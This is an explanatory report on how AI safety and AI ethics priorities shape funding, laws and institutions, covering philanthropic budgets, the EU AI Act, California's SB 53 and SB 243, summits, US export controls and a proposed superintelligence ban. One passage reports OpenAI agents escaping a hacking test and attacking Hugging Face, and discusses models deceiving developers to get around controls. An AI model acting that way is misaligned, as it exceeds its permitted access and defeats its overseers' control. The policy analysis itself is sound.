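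The largest recent effort on the public-interest side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla. The MacArthur Foundation announced the coalition in October 2025 in *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Most of the coalition's work does not look like AI ethics research. In September, for example, Humanity AI (2026) invited American nonprofits to apply for $10 million for community projects in education, work, and the arts.

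| Source of money | Amount | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security, and training and recruiting people for the field |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | The same, including grants that will last several years |
| Humanity AI, over five years | $500 million | The foundations' own grants and a shared fund, for democracy, education, culture, work and security |

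If Humanity AI spreads its money evenly, it will spend $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The real ratio could be higher or lower. Coefficient Giving counts a grant when it promises the money, so its 2026 total includes money that Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive over three years. The total excludes its biosecurity grants, more than $150 million so far in 2026, and Coefficient Giving does not mention its policy work in Washington when describing the total. Humanity AI's total includes support for artists and teachers as well as for people who investigate harm. Neither figure covers spending by governments, universities and companies.

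Individual grants show the difference in scale more clearly. The largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has approved so far is $160 million for Resolution, the alignment organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads. The coalition's shared fund made its first awards in May. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. The Resolution grant is 320 times as large as either, though both institutes have had other funders.

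This funding gap does not yet appear in the research. Roytburg and Miller's sample contains slightly more papers on ethics alone than on safety alone, but they came out before nearly all of the 2026 funding. The gap will probably appear over the next few years, since Coefficient Giving is encouraging researchers to ask for bigger budgets and higher salaries. It approved its grant to Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. The safety leaders who answered the February survey mostly wanted growth in policy and politics, but the reported billion is mainly for technical work and expanding the field.

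Some of the money for AI safety and for helping people alive today comes from the same funder. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme that offers $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) reports that the organisation has promised $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. About $1 billion of that is for 2026, roughly as much as it is committing to AI safety. Its donors are clearly still helping people alive now, but global health programmes such as malaria prevention do not address harms from AI such as wrongly refusing someone a job.

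Humanity AI is also some evidence against the idea that extinction warnings cut off funding for work on present harms, because the foundations launched it more than two years after the warnings of 2023. They might have given more, or sooner, without those warnings. But Coefficient Giving and the ten foundations have separate budgets, so an extra dollar for alignment need not mean a dollar less for workers or schools.

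The AI industry itself is a third source of money. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits to explore how AI could help with social services, the arts and local journalism. Recipients can choose not to use AI, but the programme is mostly about finding good uses for it rather than investigating harm.

Safety research also depends on the AI industry's wealth. Stan puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. That is about 40 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, so even a small part of it would transform the field. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, have much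 of their wealth invested in AI. One commenter thought such a loss might not matter, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI stalled. That is reassuring only if share prices fall because the technology has slowed down. They could also collapse because competition had made AI cheap, which would leave safety researchers with less money and just as much to do. The arrangement is awkward even without a crash, because the people who investigate AI companies have a financial reason to hope those companies do well.

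### Whether "AI safety" should cover every harm

Funders might divide their money differently if they defined AI safety differently. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI, whatever its size. They think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but in practice often treat the field as mainly about future catastrophes.

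The two philosophers ask which definition best explains what safety research has in common, and which would do most to reduce harm. On the first question, they note that a good deal of accepted safety research has no special connection with catastrophe. Most technical work uses existing models and studies problems such as how they handle unusual or hostile inputs. Large and small harms can also have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text.

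Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that an AI safety field restricted to catastrophic risk will overlook good projects and knowledgeable people. Two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, but only the one that linked its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting rules for the products they already sell. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want conferences to include both kinds of research, AI companies to avoid having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to consider projects that never mention existential risk.

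A shared organization may not be enough to unite the two communities. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists partly for that purpose, yet Roytburg and Miller point out that even its call for papers tends to put the communities' topics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious about a merger. They want researchers to work together on shared problems, but think separate communities may be worth keeping because each can follow ideas that the other would reject.

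The broad definition of safety would not include all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude work whose main aim isn't to reduce harm, such as deciding who may legitimately hold power. Helping a rejected loan applicant understand the decision could also fall outside safety, if the purpose is to explain it rather than to prevent future harm.

People who put extinction first worry that a field covering everything from offensive chatbots to human extinction would neglect the worst risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work did, but not otherwise. They suspect that it would not reduce harm more.

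This reply assumes that a committee can judge fairly how much harm each project would prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that exist. A committee choosing between an audit with measured results and a plan for controlling superintelligence may pick the audit because it is easier to defend, even if the plan would do more good on average. The worry is reasonable, but it supports reserving money for the worst risks rather than adopting a narrow definition. Medicine includes both broken wrists and pandemics, and a government can still set aside a budget for pandemics in years without one.

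The definition would matter most to a funder with a large safety budget. If Coefficient Giving spent a tenth of its 2026 AI commitments on present harms, it would match Humanity AI's average planned annual spending and still have at least $900 million for everything it funds now.

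## How the two priorities shape laws and public institutions

Legislators have to write down which companies must act, what they must do and by when, and their choice of what triggers a duty favours some harms over others. A rule that applies whenever AI helps to decide who gets a job will cover even quite simple software. People who fear extinction want powerful systems covered before anybody has used them, which a rule can do by applying once a model passes a certain size. The European Union and California have passed rules of both kinds.

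| Law | What triggers the duty | What companies must do | Harm in view | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Selling or using AI for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | Manage risks, check data, keep records, let people overrule the system | Unfair or unsafe decisions about individuals | Starts in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Large-scale damage to health, safety, rights or society | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
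| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, with most duties only for companies that earn over $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion of property | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot to Californians | Disclose that it is AI, respond to talk of suicide, protect children from sexual content | Self-harm, deception and harm to children | In force since January 2026, with yearly reports from July 2027 |

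### Europe delayed one half of its law

The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. If Derek Mobley had applied for jobs in Paris, the law would eventually have required the vendor to examine its data for bias, document how the tool worked, and design it so that a person could overrule it. The employer would have had to assign a trained person to oversee the tool and tell Mobley that AI was helping to decide on his application.

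None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force and postponed them. A briefing by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Many of the technical standards for companies were still unfinished. The firm thinks the delay does not materially reduce the work of complying. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the rules for high-risk systems excessive, agrees that little has changed and complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". A rejected job applicant would instead object to going 16 more months without the protection.

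The duties for the most powerful models stayed on schedule. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could still enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus also gave the Office authority over some of the products that model companies build on their models. So a company must now assess whether its largest model could help somebody make a biological weapon, while the vendor of a hiring tool does not yet have to check it for bias under the Act. Older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

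The timing of the delay doesn't show that concern about extinction crowded out concern about fairness. The politicians who supported the delay talked about simpler rules and European competitiveness. Duties for a handful of model developers are probably also easier to agree on than standards for everything from marking exams to controlling borders.

Europe also reserves its strictest measure, an outright ban, for present harms. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The Omnibus added the ninth ban, which takes effect this month and covers AI that makes sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. None of the nine bans prohibits AI above a certain level of ability.

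The definition of systemic risk used in the AI Act's *Article 55* covers both priorities, since it mentions fundamental rights as well as public safety. The Commission's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, is narrower. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination, which an early draft listed, is not among them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. A company can accept rules about catastrophe while resisting rules about whose work it trains on, much as Gebru would predict.

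### Two Californian laws, signed two weeks apart

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and SB 243 on 13 October. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, but its threshold of 50 victims is far below anything Bostrom would call existential. Companies have the same duties under the law for a risk of 60 deaths as for a risk of human extinction. The law doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. Companies choose their own safety standards, and the state can punish them for not publishing those standards, breaking them, or lying about them.

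Whether California law would require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face depends on how the law defines a "critical safety incident". Companies have to report such incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of hacking, not of deception, so a lawyer could argue either side. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office,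 OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the breach. Even if the law applied, the state might not hear of a similar attack until about four weeks after it began.

Unlike most AI laws, SB 53 covers models that companies use only internally. The largest developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from these models. MacCarthy and Beier want oversight of internal experiments, and this is a small step towards it.

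SB 243 covers companion chatbots but not customer-service bots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and must remind children every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a person. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is larger. Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe the law's main duties. The difference in who can enforce the two laws suits the harms, because a teenager's parents know that something has gone wrong, while a company's failure to publish a risk assessment has not yet injured anyone who could sue.

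Both laws could face federal court challenges. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, though an executive order cannot repeal them. By contrast, California Governor Newsom in September ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, as the Associated Press reports in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

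### From safety to security and growth

Governments' priorities have changed faster than their laws, and the international summits on AI show how. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also mentioned bias and privacy, but the meeting was mainly about the largest risks. The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes around that time.

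In Seoul in May 2024, the hosts put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. Sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. For people who put extinction first, these promises are the most concrete result from the summits, but they are voluntary, and each company sets its own limits.

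The French government called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and used it to announce large investments. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government objected that the statement included too little about national security and global governance. India's AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, focused on development, skills, and access to AI for poorer countries. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration.

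Extinction risk moved down the agenda between the Bletchley and Delhi summits, but Gebru's concerns did not replace it. Fairness at the later summits mostly meant a fair share of AI's benefits. This does not help a worker whom an algorithm has wrongly rejected, though it matters a great deal to countries without data centres.

Britain and the United States also changed their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for cyber and weapons risks, assesses foreign AI, and serves as the industry's main contact in government. In July the administration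 used its AI plan to direct the center's parent agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

Security and growth therefore displaced both of the older priorities, but work on bias lost more ground than work on extinction risk. An official who worries about biological weapons will fund some of the same tests as one who worries about extinction, while work on bias had no similar overlap with security. The British institute also began a £15 million programme of alignment research in July 2025.

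By September 2026 extinction risk from AI was back in the news, but Trump still described AI as a race. At the United Nations he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he also said the winner of the race to superintelligence "wins", and that he said this the same week China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit. Representative Ro Khanna asked Trump and Xi to agree on basic inspections and safety standards.

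### Early access and an export ban

The Trump administration nevertheless took more control over advanced models in 2026 than any earlier government. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June, calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

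Anthropic's experience is one reason to doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Anthropic shut the models down for everybody because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The administration blamed the company, and an official said that Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust, as quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic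 “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, and Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because other companies still offered similar capabilities.

The letter shows that the United States already has a crude version of MIRI's "off switch". A single department cut off all users' access to two of the world's most capable models without a new law or a court hearing. But MIRI's plan depends on rules made in advance, and in this case the public learned the grounds for the decision afterwards from an unnamed official. People who put institutions first could reasonably cite the episode as a warning, because an administration could use the same power against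 a company it disliked.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the first bill in Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

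*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, uses a broader definition of superintelligence than most. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. AI that only equaled human abilities would therefore qualify. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

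The bill goes further by banning systems with "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that it would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or use a system with even one of six traits. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. The article concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current AI, and that its criminal penalties would apply to people who broke it recklessly as well as on purpose.

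That reading looks correct, but it is a weaker objection than the magazine thinks. If the danger comes from AI that improves itself, a useful ban has to apply before superintelligence exists. The bill's vagueness is a bigger problem. The bill counts any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and an engineer facing 20 years in prison should be able to tell which characteristics those are. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. That ban would also need a definition, because the broader bill mentions the term only once, without defining it.

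Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. It had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress and will expire when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats won control in the November elections, so a new version could get further, but Trump could still veto it.

In March, Sanders had introduced a Senate bill that addressed both priorities. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That law would have to cover workers' wellbeing, privacy and civil rights as well as "the future of humanity". A moratorium can unite people who agree only that development is going too fast, but they would have to agree on priorities when they wrote the law that ended it.

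### A consumer lawsuit about the end of the world

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The complaint relies on the companies' own warnings and on cyberattacks their systems have carried out. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint objects to "unsafe products" and to "ones that could kill us all". *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (Public Citizen, 2026) puts biological weapons and cyberattacks in its headline, so extinction is not the only harm at issue.

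The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. People normally use the law against practices such as false advertising and hidden fees. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint challenges five practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. No court has ruled on the case yet.

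The law appeals to people who fear extinction because a judge can order a company to stop a practice, whereas a damages claim would have to wait for the disaster. But private plaintiffs must show that the practice has already cost them money or property, and superintelligence has not yet caused any such loss. The nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it has diverted staff and money to counter a practice that threatens its mission. They would still have to persuade a judge that building advanced AI is unlawful or unfair when no statute forbids it, and that a court rather than a legislature should halt an entire industry. A complete freeze looks unlikely, but a narrower order or the disclosure of internal documents during the case seems more achievable.

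One of the plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar ban in September because it preferred "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, it asked a judge for a freeze. The positions are compatible, since a court order can be temporary, but they suggest that some advocates quickly lost patience with Congress.

A Florida suit applies the same kind of law to harm that has already happened. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's unfair trade practices law and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians. The state doesn't need to prove anything about future AI. If it wins, other states will have an example to follow. But a penalty for past harm to users would not make OpenAI stop training larger models.

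### Which rules each side supports

The positions in this table are tendencies, and people who share a ranking often disagree about a particular rule.

| Proposal | Extinction first | Present harms first | Institutions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models | Mostly for, to stop a dangerous system before release | Wary, because a high threshold can exempt products already on sale | Against, because licences concentrate power |
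| Liability for harm | For, but useless after an extinction | Strongly for, because victims get a remedy | For, where someone can trace the harm to a product |
| Independent audits | For, to find dangerous abilities and hidden goals | For, to find errors and bias | For, before release and regularly afterwards |
| Incident reports | For, as a warning of loss of control | For, as a record of who is being hurt | Strongly for, because policy needs better evidence |
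| Whistleblower protection | For | For | For |
| A ban on superintelligence | MIRI and Krueger for; others prefer a slowdown | Mostly uninterested, because they think superintelligence is a fantasy | Against, because enforcement would need intrusive controls |

A legislature can adopt one of the apparent compromises in the middle rows and still serve only one side. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, but under SB 53 a biased hiring model would never produce a reportable incident, however many people it rejected. SB 53's whistleblower protections are similarly narrow. The main ones cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and who report to the authorities or inside the company. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining and posted his warning on X, would probably have had to rely on other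 laws.

A law could easily close these gaps by protecting any employee who reports a serious danger and by requiring reports of discrimination as well as loss of control. It could do both without weakening anything that people on the other side want. The changes would mostly mean more paperwork and a larger staff to read the reports.

### Where one side's gain is another's loss

Some conflicts would remain even if everyone had plenty of time and money. The sharpest is over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote them, while people who fear loss of control worry that nobody can recall them once they are released. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic worked only because the models ran on computers that the company controlled. The same letter would have achieved almost nothing if thousands of people had already downloaded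 Fable 5.

Present-harms advocates have reasons both to support and to oppose open models. A researcher can test an open model for bias without asking the company's permission, but a man who wants fake nude pictures of a colleague can also run one at home, where Europe's new ban on such apps will be hard to enforce. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the EU's compromise, under which open models can be exempt from some duties but those with systemic risk must still meet the extra safety requirements. Those requirements make sense for tests before release, but they help less with what people do to the model later, including removing its safeguards.

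A similar conflict exists over the power a government would need to enforce a ban. Published criteria, time limits and a right of appeal would make that power harder to abuse, but few of these protections exist, as the Trump administration's unpublished framework shows. Even with those protections, people who fear extinction have to argue that AI is more dangerous than a government with that much power.

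People who distrust AI companies disagree about how much those companies should keep secret. Gebru wants companies to disclose how they build their models, while Christiano wants them to guard their methods from thieves. Much of what Gebru asks for, such as where the data came from and how often the product makes mistakes, would be little help to a thief. Details of how a company trains its models would help both critics and thieves, but an inspector sworn to secrecy could check them without publishing them. The public would then have to trust the inspector, and Gebru already distrusts METR, the best-known candidate for the job.
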